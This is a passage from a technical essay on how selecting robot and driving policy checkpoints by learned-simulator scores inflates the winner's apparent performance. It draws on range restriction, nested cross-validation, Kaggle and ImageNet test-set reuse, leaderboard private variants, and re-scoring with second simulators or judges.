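| 10 points | 0.82 | 0.55 | 67% |
| 5 points | 0.58 | 0.24 | 34% |
| 3 points | 0.39 | 0.10 | 16% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. Statisticians call the drop in correlation "range restriction". A developer could validate this simulator on policies from several laboratories, report r = 0.94, and then use it to rank 50 checkpoints from one training run, where r is 0.58.

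In this bell-curve model, the winner's true lead over the pool average is, on average, r times the lead of the truly best policy, where r is the correlation between simulator scores and true rates. With r = 0.58 and a spread of 5 points in true rates, the best of 50 checkpoints leads by 11.2 points and the winner by 0.58 × 11.2, or 6.5. The share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is r², shown in the last column, and the rest is score inflation. Both rules require the correlation in the pool being ranked, which a validation study on other policies doesn't measure.

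The third column matters because noise in the real trials also lowers the measured correlation. A study with few real trials can therefore make its simulator look worse than it is.

Many validation pools contain policies of widely varying quality, some by design. Tseng and colleagues trained policies for different numbers of steps to get this variation. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of r = 0.953 with a reference simulator for checkpoints saved every 250 passes through the data, from early in training until convergence.

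The eight RoboWorld policies probably differ a lot as well. Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to show places where nobody had tested the policies, such as spacecraft interiors, underwater stations and mine tunnels. The resulting scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. A ranking that changes so little in such different settings must reflect large differences in general ability. Some tests fail to detect such differences. Jain and colleagues tested five policies whose real performance ranged from poor to good, and nearly all scored between 90 and 95 percent on LIBERO.

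The Gemini Robotics trials are an example of range restriction. For five of the checkpoints, the team also compared simulated and real results after adding coloured cloths, plush toys or unfamiliar objects to the scenes. The correlation was strong for the cloths and toys. It was weaker when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, because every checkpoint then had a low success rate, which left little difference between them to detect.

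A very accurate simulator would still be useful for comparing policies with similar true scores. If the true scores of the RoboWorld policies had a spread of 20 points, r = 0.989 would imply a total error of only about 3 points. With the same error, the correlation would be about 0.86 among checkpoints with a spread of 5 points and 0.71 among those with a spread of 3. These correlations could be higher if the checkpoints share most of their errors, or lower if a few of them trigger a flaw that the eight validated policies never did.

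### Evidence from checkpoints that are close in quality

The best evidence on close candidates comes from methods that score checkpoints by comparing predicted actions with recorded ones. Because these methods don't use a simulator, their error rates don't carry over to learned simulators, but the effect of ranking candidates that perform similarly still applies.

RACE, the method of Kim and colleagues, ranked the best of 12 checkpoints first only 44 percent of the time, but ranked it in the top three 75 percent of the time and in the top five 95 percent. Its normalized regret was 0.082, which would be a loss of about 4 points in a run where the best and worst checkpoints differ by 50. Choosing by validation loss, the policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations, picked the best checkpoint 31 percent of the time and had a regret of 0.238. The MMRVs were much closer, 0.030 for RACE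 and 0.042 for validation loss. MMRV averages over the whole pool, so it reflects little of the difference in how well the two methods choose a checkpoint.

The 44 percent figure probably makes the method look slightly worse than it is. Kim and colleagues identified the best checkpoint from 200 rollouts of each, which leaves up to 3.5 points of noise, so the checkpoint with the highest measured rate was sometimes not the best. In those cases, even a method that picked the best checkpoint would have been marked wrong.

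They then ran 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, testing ten checkpoints of each of two kinds of policy on three tasks. For one kind, a competing method reached a moderate correlation mainly because it separated the early checkpoints from the rest. It could hardly distinguish the later ones, which are those a team would consider using.

Cowling (2026) tested range restriction more directly in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, comparing the errors of 82 checkpoints on held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 real rollouts. The checkpoints covered four policy types and were trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball. For the policy type ACT, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88, so lower error went with more success. But knowing only how many demonstrations each checkpoint had trained on would have given about −0.89. Among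 ACT checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation was +0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other policy types also showed no clear relationship once the amount of data was equal.

With about 11 real rollouts per checkpoint, the measured rates have standard errors of up to 15 percentage points, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. However, prediction error clearly did not capture a large difference in behavior among four versions of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. They started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, but their prediction errors differed by about 1 percent.

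Cowling's comparison across policy types shows that a top rank can badly mislead. Among the models trained on all 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. Part of this reversal arose because the errors covered different lengths of time for different policy types. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data, mostly because the arm never left its resting position. Recorded demonstrations can't reveal this failure because they always show a moving arm. A learned simulator runs the policy in closed loop, so it could in principle show an arm that never starts.

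### When the ranking is good enough

A high correlation is still useful. If the candidates differ as widely as the validated policies did, the simulator will usually pick a good one. With a spread of 20 points and the running example's errors, the winner of a pool of eight would on average be only about 1.6 points worse than the best candidate, and its score would be inflated by about 3.3 points. That may be accurate enough for a team that wants to know which of several training methods works at all, or which runs have failed.

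Choosing a shortlist requires less accuracy from the simulator than choosing a single policy. In the running example with 50 close checkpoints, the top scorer has an average true rate of 66.5 percent, against 71.2 percent for the best checkpoint. The best of the five highest scorers averages about 70 percent, so a team that can identify it by other means, such as real trials, avoids most of the selection loss. The 95 percent top-five hit rate reported by Kim and colleagues also supports using a shortlist, although five out of 12 is a generous one.

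In both cases the team uses the order and ignores the numbers, which can still be far too high.

### A measurement that nobody seems to have made

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured score inflation directly for robots or cars. Doing so would require ranking a large pool of policies in a learned simulator, testing the winner in the real world, and subtracting the simulator's average error over the pool from its error on the winner. The largest data set in this field, 324,000 simulated segments from Ma and colleagues, comes from a competition between simulators that more than 100 teams entered. It supports comparisons among simulators, and the study's central measure is correlation.

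The most closely related work is about decisions in other fields. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys papers that use a fitted model to choose a decision rule and then use the same model to estimate how well the rule will do. Very few correct for the winner's curse. Many instead offer evidence that the model is accurate or well calibrated, but the 2026 paper shows that such a model can still predict gains that don't exist, even if the data come from a randomized trial. The size of the effect may differ when picking from 50 finished checkpoints, because the paper's examples optimize the rule against the model, which exploits the model's errors more thoroughly.

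The missing experiment is feasible. For the running example, a team could run 400 real trials of the winner, plus eight of each of the 50 checkpoints to estimate the shared bias. The standard error of the winner's excess would be about 3.4 points, compared with an expected inflation of 12.8 points. The 800 trials would take 32 hours at the OpenVLA developers' pace and are about half as many as the Gemini Robotics team ran. One pool would give only one winner's error, so estimating the average would require several pools.

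## Evidence from hyperparameter tuning and reused test sets

Direct measurements of score inflation are missing for robots and cars, but machine-learning researchers have long studied the same problem in hyperparameter tuning. A developer trains a model with each of several settings, scores each version on a validation set (examples held back from training), and keeps the version with the best score. A team that picks a checkpoint by its simulator score is selecting in the same way. In both cases the scores come from a limited sample, so the winner depends partly on luck.

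Validation examples in hyperparameter tuning are usually real data like the data the model will be used on, so a large enough validation set brings every score close to its true value and removes the inflation. Rollouts come from the simulator and repeat its errors, so running more of them doesn't remove those errors. The evidence from tuning therefore applies to rollout noise, and only loosely to policy-specific simulator error.

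### Tuning past the best setting

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied kernel ridge regression, a classification method whose accuracy depends heavily on a few hyperparameters. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution, which let them calculate every classifier's true error. For each dataset, an optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower an error estimate from four-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation of this kind splits the data into four parts, trains on three, tests on the fourth, and averages the error over the four choices of test part.

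Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validation error kept falling. The true error fell at first but rose slowly after about 30 to 40 steps, because the optimizer had started to fit chance features of the 64 points.

In the running example, adding checkpoints did not make the winner worse as long as the new ones were as good on average as the first ones. With an optimizer, later candidates may not be as good on average, because it builds each one from the current one and moves wherever the simulator score improves. This problem arises when a team keeps adjusting its training settings to raise the score, but not when it only ranks finished checkpoints.

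Tuning more hyperparameters gives the optimizer more ways to overfit the selection score. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with two hyperparameters to a version with a separate scale for every input feature. The larger version includes the smaller one as a special case, so its best possible setting cannot be worse. After tuning, it had the better selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but on 8 of those 11 it made more errors on test data. On the "heart" dataset, going from 2 hyperparameters to 14 improved the selection score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7 to 22.8 percent.

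### Why a noisy score can be worse than a biased one

A score's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as the lack of bias that researchers often praise. To choose well, a developer only needs the best-scoring setting to be close to the truly best one.

One experiment showed the effect of variance by training classifiers on one fixed dataset and choosing their hyperparameters with 100 different validation sets. With 64 points in each validation set, the chosen settings varied widely, and some of the classifiers were far too simple or far too complex. With 256 points, the choices clustered around the best setting, and most of those that missed it had a true error nearly as low.

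Suppose the team with 50 checkpoints can use either of two simulators, neither of which has policy-specific error. One is right on average but so slow that the team has time for only 25 rollouts per checkpoint. The other scores every checkpoint 10 points too low on average but is fast enough for 100 rollouts per checkpoint. The winner's true rate averages 65.1 percent with the unbiased simulator and 68.0 percent with the biased one. The biased simulator's top score also happens to be closer to its winner's true rate, averaging 65.7 percent, about 2 points too low. The unbiased simulator's top score averages about 85 percent, some 20 points too high.

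The biased simulator does better here only because its bias is the same for every policy. Cawley and Talbot use "bias" more broadly, for any error that remains after averaging over many samples. That definition would include simulator error that differs between policies.

### Tuning on data that contain no signal

The inflation is easiest to see when there is nothing to learn. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes. Each sample had 6,000 random measurements, simulating gene activity, with the same distribution in both classes. Any classifier would be wrong 50 percent of the time on new data.

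Researchers tuned two kinds of classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validation error. That lowest error averaged 37.8 percent for one kind and 41.7 percent for the other. In more than a fifth of the datasets, it was over 20 percentage points too low.

All the settings were equally useless, so the candidates did not differ in true quality. Varma and Simon note that if each of K independent estimates is as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest is below the true value with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, or 99.9 percent for ten settings.

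### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training. Varma and Simon set aside one of the 40 samples and tuned the classifier on the other 39 with ordinary cross-validation. They then trained it on those 39 with the best setting and tested it on the remaining sample. They repeated this for each of the 40 samples and averaged the results. In this procedure, called nested cross-validation, an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop tests the tuned classifier on data not used to choose them. On the data without signal, the nested estimate of the error averaged 54.2 percent, while the true error was 50.0 percent. Varma and Simon attribute the slight overestimate to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

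A common shortcut is to tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then cross-validate with them fixed, which means the test data have already influenced the settings. Compared with retuning inside each round of cross-validation, the shortcut made the error look lower on all 13 of Cawley and Talbot's datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on 11, although the classifier had only two hyperparameters. In many cases, the difference was about as large as the typical gap between competing classifiers.

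A robotics team could use nested cross-validation without retraining anything. It would divide its 100 starting scenes into ten groups, pick the top checkpoint on nine of them, and record that checkpoint's score on the tenth. It would repeat this with each group held out in turn and average the ten scores. In the running example with a simulator that is right on average, the result would average about 67.8 percent, close to the winner's true rate of 68.0 and far below the top score of 75.7. Different rounds may pick different checkpoints, so the result describes the selection procedure rather than any single policy.

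If the simulator also has 5 points of policy-specific error, the nested estimate would average about 72.8 percent, while the winner's true rate would average 66.5 percent. The estimate would be too high because the tenth group of scenes has independent sampling error but is run in the same simulator, so it shares the simulator's error for each policy.

### A protocol that rewards noisy selection

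Cawley and Talbot also examined a protocol that many studies had used to save computing time. Researchers tuned on only the first five of many random splits of a dataset, took the median of the five values for each hyperparameter, and tested every split with those medians. The median of five noisy choices is usually better than any one of them, so the measured performance was better than a user who tuned once would get. This happened even when none of the test data was used in the tuning.

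Even when applied to every classifier, the protocol unfairly favoured kernel ridge regression over a rival method, by a statistically significant amount on 5 of the 13 datasets. Cawley and Talbot then varied the noise in the selection score for kernel ridge regression. With the noisiest scores, the method did poorly under strict testing but not under the median protocol, which therefore helped most where selection was least reliable.

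Robotics teams can also reward noise when they compare two training methods by their top simulator scores. Suppose each method produces 50 checkpoints, with true success rates drawn from the same distribution, and the team scores the first method's checkpoints on 25 rollouts each and the second's on 100. The first method's top score averages about 85 percent and the second's about 76 percent, although the second method's top-scoring checkpoint is truly better by about 3 points on average.

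### Image classifiers and Kaggle contests

Selection sometimes does much less harm than this. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of published progress in image recognition might be largely luck. They studied ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost a decade. They collected 10,000 new test images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, with the former leader coming third.

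Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder, not because models had adapted to the old test images. Adaptation should have made the newest models lose the most, since their developers had had the most chances to tune on the old images. The newest models instead lost slightly less than older ones, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The drop is therefore mostly a bias shared by the models.

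The order stayed stable partly because the models varied widely in accuracy, from 21 to 83 percent on the old images. The order did change at the top, where only 0.4 points separated first place from fourth, and the fourth-placed model moved up to first.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the contest, but a private part decides the final ranking. In most of the contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and it was about as often negative as positive. An average over all submissions is weak evidence about the winner, so they also looked at the top tenth of submissions. In the four largest of these accuracy-scored contests, the gap for that group was at most about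 one point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores still generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably.

The size of the test sets explains much of this. The largest contest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. With that many examples, each score has a standard error of at most 0.1 points. Even if all the submissions' errors were independent, the √(2 ln K) limit would keep the average inflation below half a point.

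That limit assumes that contestants fix their entries before seeing any scores, but in practice they see scores while they are still revising. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, note that someone who exploits earlier scores can bias the result by as much as √(k/n), for k models and n test examples. In the largest contest, this would be about 38 percentage points, but no bias near that size occurred.

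Mania and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with 62 percent if their mistakes had been independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the inflation among equally good models by just over a third. For candidates chosen in advance, the size of the test set matters far more. Using ImageNet's 50,000 test images instead of 100 cuts the inflation by a factor of about 22.

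### Which of these conditions hold for simulator pools

The robot studies described earlier used between 80 and about 520 simulated rollouts per policy, far fewer than the 10,000 test examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable minimum. Running 10,000 rollouts for each of 50 checkpoints would take about 12,000 hours of computing at RoboWorld's speed.

The rollouts would also have to start from many different scenes. One of the Kaggle contests with unusually large gaps had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Similarly, 10,000 rollouts in seven kitchens would be little evidence of how well a policy works in a new kitchen.

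Simulator pools are more likely to meet the condition that candidates be similar. Mania and colleagues also trained 320 image classifiers with randomly chosen hyperparameters and saved ten checkpoints of each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50 percent accuracy agreed with each other much more often than expected by chance. Checkpoints of a robot policy are probably similar too, but their rollouts can diverge, whereas a classifier gives one answer to a fixed image. The team therefore has to measure how closely the checkpoints' outcomes agree on the same scenes.

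Most importantly, the Kaggle and ImageNet test sets contained real data. The new ImageNet photographs were harder for all the models by a similar amount, whereas learned simulators can bias scores towards one policy over another, as the *WorldFailBench* comparisons showed. A team could still have this bias with samples as large as Kaggle's. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set.

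### The best of many private variants

A more recent case comes from Chatbot Arena, a language-model leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A company could test many variants there privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

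To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. The intervals extend about 21 points in each direction. If they are 95 percent intervals, the highest score among 27 equally good variants with independent errors would be about 21 points too high on average.

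LMArena also said that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. The software developer Willison objected that this does not address the paper's point. The rule would prevent inflation only if the published score excluded the votes that led the company to choose that model. Some of the benefit of private testing is real, however, because a company that tests 27 different variants can usually release a better model than a company that tests one.

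Published scores show the same inflation. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling this gap to the full number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

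On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 models on 500 programming tasks, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of those times by less than 0.9 points. If all 173 models had been as good as the leaders and had independent errors, the inflation would have been about 5 points. The estimate is smaller because most models are well behind the leaders and all of them attempt the same tasks.

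*SOTA or Luck?* also runs a more direct check, choosing the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The first score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. The 2.38-point error is larger than most of the full-benchmark estimates partly because scores from half as many tasks are noisier.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, asked how many undisclosed variants a company could have tested before its model's published lead lost statistical support. In their examples, a company that tested 27 related variants would need the same lead as one that tested between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the related variants' scores are correlated. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than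 the one ranked just below it lacked statistical support even before any allowance for undisclosed variants.

The similarity of the variants is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small language model and tested them on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The versions' results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.90. But the ranking used the plain average of the two benchmark scores, and 91 percent of the random variation in that average came from the smaller benchmark, where the versions agreed much less, so the errors in the average score had a correlation of only 0.46. This correlation also depends on what a new test would change. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

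Driving scores could behave the same way. Fifty checkpoints may drive almost identically in 99 percent of scenes, but if most of the noise in their scores comes from a few near-collisions that they handle differently, the inflation can be almost as large as for unrelated policies.

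## Re-scoring the winner with new rollouts, new scenes or a second simulator

The simplest correction for a lucky score is to choose the winner on one set of results and report its score on another. In the running example with 5 points of policy-specific simulator error, the top score averages about 79 percent. If the team runs the winner again in the same simulator, with new scenes and new random seeds, its score averages about 73 percent, because the luck that helped it win does not repeat. The new score is still about 6.5 points above the winner's true success rate, which averages 66.5 percent, because the simulator's error on this checkpoint raises both scores by the same amount.

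The new results have to replace the old ones, because averaging the two scores would give about 76 percent and keep half of the luck. When Zhang and colleagues remeasured the effects of their 60 scene changes, they left out the runs they had used to pick them. They also kept all 60 changes, even if an effect shrank or reversed in the new runs, because dropping those would have been a second round of selection.

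A team also selects a second time if it re-scores the winner, dislikes the result and moves on to the runner-up. Suppose the team requires a score of 75 percent, and five checkpoints each have a long-run success rate of 70 percent in the simulator. Each has a 16 percent chance of reaching at least 75 successes in 100 new rollouts, so a team that re-scores them in turn until one passes has about a 59 percent chance of accepting one.

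Some researchers already separate selection from evaluation. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that work through a computer's command line, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and reports its results on a different benchmark. It repeats that final evaluation three times and notes that the spread of the results describes one fixed checkpoint. Another training run could turn out differently. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measures how much robot policies vary between training seeds and between tests of the same checkpoint, and finds that Diffusion Policy is the least repeatable in both cases. A team that retrains the winning recipe before deployment has a new policy, so the old re-score doesn't apply to it.

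A re-score close to the first score shows that the first score contained little luck, but not that it is close to the winner's true rate. If the team had chosen on 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the top score would average 76.3 percent and the re-score 75.6 percent, but the winner's true rate would average 67.8 percent.

### What each kind of repetition draws afresh

| What the team repeats | Errors it draws afresh | Errors it keeps |
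| --- | --- | --- |
| Same scenes, new random seeds | Chance in the policy and the simulator | Luck of the scenes; simulator and judge error |
| New scenes and new seeds | All rollout noise | Simulator and judge error |
| As above, in a retrained copy of the simulator | Also accidents of the simulator's training | Effects of its design and data; judge error |
| As above, in a simulator of another design | Also errors peculiar to the first design | Gaps in the common training data; judge error |
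| As above, in a simulator trained on other data | Also errors peculiar to the first dataset | Gaps that both datasets have; judge error |
| Same videos, another judge | Mistakes peculiar to the first judge | Rollout noise; simulator error; mistakes common to both judges |

For the re-scoring in the first row, the team has to make sure that the seeds change. *WorldFailBench* distinguishes seeds for the scene, the policy's random choices and the simulator's video generation. Its launch scripts set the policy seed to 0 or 42 by default, and one of the simulators derives its generation seeds from a fixed schedule. If a team re-ran its winner from the same scenes with such defaults, it could get much the same videos and mistake them for confirmation.

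Re-scoring the winner with new seeds on the same scenes removes only part of the luck in its score. Suppose half the variance of the rollout noise comes from scenes that happen to suit one checkpoint better than another. The winner would then score about 76 percent on the same 100 scenes, compared with 73 percent on new scenes.

### When a second simulator helps

New rollouts in the same simulator cannot remove the remaining 6.5 points. A second simulator can, to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. Let c be the correlation between the two simulators' policy-specific errors across checkpoints, and suppose those errors are equally large in both. The second simulator then overrates the winner by c × 6.5 points on average, so that

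winner's average score in the second simulator = 66.5 + 6.5 × c

This formula leaves out any bias the second simulator has toward the whole pool. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the score averages 66.5 percent, which is correct. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it averages about 70 percent. If both simulators make the same mistakes, it averages 73 percent, the same as if the team had kept using the first simulator.

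If the two simulators' errors are independent, the second score no longer favours the winner and is right on average. It will still typically be about 5 points too high or too low, because the second simulator has its own 5-point error on each checkpoint.

The team also has to run some of the other checkpoints in the second simulator. If that simulator scores every policy 10 points lower than the first one does, the winner's score will drop by 10 points for a reason unrelated to selection. The relevant measure is the winner's lead over the pool's average, which in the example is about 13 points on new rollouts in the first simulator and 6.5 points in an independent second one.

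The team cannot tell from the two sets of scores how independent the simulators' errors are. Suppose it scores all 50 checkpoints in both simulators, with so many rollouts that noise disappears, and finds a correlation of 0.75 between the scores. The true success rates and the simulator errors might both have a standard deviation of 5 points, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two simulators' errors. Or the true rates might have a standard deviation of 6.1 points and the errors 3.5 points, with no correlation between the errors. In both cases, the winner would average about 76 percent in the first simulator and 72 in the second, but its true rate would average 68 percent in the first case and 72 in the second. If the errors in the first case had been independent, the correlation between the scores would have been only 0.5, so close agreement between simulators can be a sign that they share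 errors.

### Why simulators make the same mistakes

A simulator has to extrapolate to situations that are rare in its training data. Two simulators trained on the same recordings have the same gaps in their data and may fill them in the same way. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that in simpler prediction tasks, different models trained on the same data made correlated errors, especially if their designs were similar.

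In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to re-scoring a winner with a second evaluator. They studied reward models, which predict how much people would like a language model's answer. They trained five base models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then trained each one further in five separate runs. This gave 25 reward models per task and model size. One reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and the others scored its pick.

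Reward models built on other base models scored the winning answers clearly lower than the reward model that had picked them. Those built on the same base model still scored the winners too high. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, so test accuracy did not reveal this difference, which persisted in larger models. For robotics, this suggests that two simulators fine-tuned from the same video generator are a weaker check on each other than two built from different generators. The size of the effect may differ, since reward models score text and do not run a policy in closed loop.

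Averaging or otherwise combining the scores of five reward models reduced the problem. This worked best when the models were built on different base models, but all five still shared some errors. For example, every model in one ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

Robot simulators of different designs also share errors. The seven in *WorldFailBench* had different origins, but Zhang and colleagues trained them all further on the same expert recordings. In the block-ranking task described earlier, one simulator correctly showed FastWAM failing to grasp the small block in 66 percent of episodes, but the other six showed this in between 6 and 30 percent. A team that compared two of those six would have found that they roughly agreed on a wrong answer.

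The shared errors are not always optimistic. In one LIBERO test, turning a book by another 10 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 to 70 percent. Three of the six simulators tested there showed no successes at either angle. Over all the LIBERO scene changes in that test, no simulator got the direction of the effect right more than 17.5 percent of the time for any type of change, while a rerun of the reference managed 85 to 95 percent. (A prediction of no change counts as wrong, which is how a simulator can do worse than a coin toss.)

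However, the simulators failed in different ways. On RoboTwin, Ctrl-World predicted the direction correctly for 76 percent of size changes but only 36 percent of rotations, while GE-Sim was correct for 42 percent of size changes and 59 percent of rotations. Re-scoring with a simulator of a different design therefore redraws some of the error, though nobody has measured how much for a pool of checkpoints.

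A second simulator of the same type can repeat the first one's wrong ranking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three robot policies in five learned simulators that generate video in a compressed code. When the simulators used just two computing steps per prediction, those whose code was designed only to reconstruct images ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real ranking. The two simulators whose code was suited to prediction over time kept the right order. The paper's standard errors for this comparison account for the choice of tasks but not the training seed, so they don't show whether retrained simulators would rank the policies the same way.

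Training the second simulator on different data helps only if those data fill gaps in the first dataset. If both datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, both simulators will have been trained on few failed grasps. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared its simulator with a baseline on three policies and three tasks, and both made the tasks easier than in reality. With only five real rollouts per policy and task, this is weak evidence about any one policy, but it shows that two simulators can both be too optimistic, so agreement between them doesn't make either one trustworthy.

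A team could also choose its checkpoint with the method of Kim and colleagues, which compares predicted actions with recorded ones, and use the simulator only to score the winner. If the two methods' errors are independent, the simulator is no more likely to overrate the winner than any other checkpoint. However, the team may choose a worse checkpoint this way than with the simulator, and Kim and colleagues warn that their score gives a relative ranking, not a success rate.

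### Another judge

A team can change the judge without generating new rollouts, but reusing the old videos keeps the luck in those rollouts and the simulator's errors. The new judge may also repeat the old one's mistakes. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 automated judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on physical contact.

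When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to reason that the attempt had succeeded. A second judge with this tendency would accept many of the same doubtful videos, so a checkpoint that often ends its attempts in an unclear position would benefit from both judges. Judges trained to detect failures mostly did worse than general-purpose models, and two of them answered "failure" almost every time, so a judge with different errors is not necessarily better.

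*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two general-purpose models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 60 percent on another, about double the baseline rate or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A team that replaces its judge with the best available alternative may therefore choose one that makes the same mistakes.

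### Large gains where none are possible

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, February 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a second model can preserve the winner's curse, though it is not about robotics. It surveys ten years of the journal *Management Science* and finds 55 papers that reported the benefit of a decision rule learned from data. Fifty-three of them estimated the benefit with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same fitted model to find the rule and to evaluate it. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data.

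To see how large the error could be, they simulated assigning refugees to American cities so that more of them find work. They took the characteristics of the refugees and the 43 locations from an earlier study. A person's chance of employment was the average of one number for the person and one for the location, so no person was especially suited to any place. With every location filled to capacity, all assignments, including random ones, therefore produced the same expected employment.

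Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees assigned 1,000 new ones. The earlier study's method estimated an employment increase of about 60 percent, when the real increase was zero. Published estimates for refugee matching range from 22 to 75 percent.

Re-scoring with models trained on resampled versions of the data removed most of the false gain for only one of the three model types, honest random forests. The false gain shrank but remained large for boosted decision trees, and it was as large as before for LASSO, a regression that sets weak effects to zero. Even with honest random forests, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin saw sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation.

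A method that uses only observed outcomes had no such bias. It counts only people who happened to go where the new rule would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. With 43 locations, few people qualified, so its estimates were too noisy to settle the question.

### Two ways for a model to mislead twice

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin also constructed two small examples to show why this happens even with good models and separate data. In the first, the model has the wrong shape. Imagine a dose between 0 and 1 whose benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data from randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line is

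predicted benefit = 99.5 × dose

The fitted line's typical error (root mean square) is only about 6, because doses above 0.99 are rare. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, so the analyst picks that dose and expects a benefit of 99.5. The actual benefit is zero. A second analyst with new data would fit the same line and confirm the forecast.

In the second example, the model has the correct form, but its fitting method introduces a bias. Each person has a trait x, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. People live in one of two cities, A and B. The average outcome is b × x in both cities, where b is a positive number, so moving people between them has no benefit. Nearly everyone in the data lives in B. The model includes one effect of x that applies in both cities and an extra effect that applies only in B. The data show that the two effects add up to b but give little evidence of how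 b is divided between them.

Many fitting methods prevent wild estimates by penalizing large coefficients, which statisticians call regularization. Here the penalty is smallest when the two effects are equal, so each becomes b/2. The model then predicts b × x in city B but only b/2 × x in city A. For people with a negative x, city A looks better because the predicted loss is half as large. The rule sends them there, and the model predicts an average gain of

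b / (2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2 × b

when the true gain is zero. The model is very accurate on past data, where almost nobody lives in A. If the analyst splits the data in two and fits a model to each half, both models divide b equally and predict the same false gain.

None of the usual safeguards is sufficient here. High accuracy and good calibration describe average performance on past decisions, while the new rule moves people into cases that were rare in those data. Randomized data prevent hidden differences between groups but can contain few examples of the cases that matter. Sample splitting makes the two models' random errors independent, but it does not remove errors that both models make for the same reason.

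Robot recordings can have the same weakness. In successful demonstrations, an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes on it and lifts. A simulator can predict those recordings accurately without learning when a grasp should fail. A second simulator trained on a separate half of the recordings would have the same gap, and both could overrate a checkpoint that often grasps badly.

### The dispute over the refugee data, and what carries over to checkpoints

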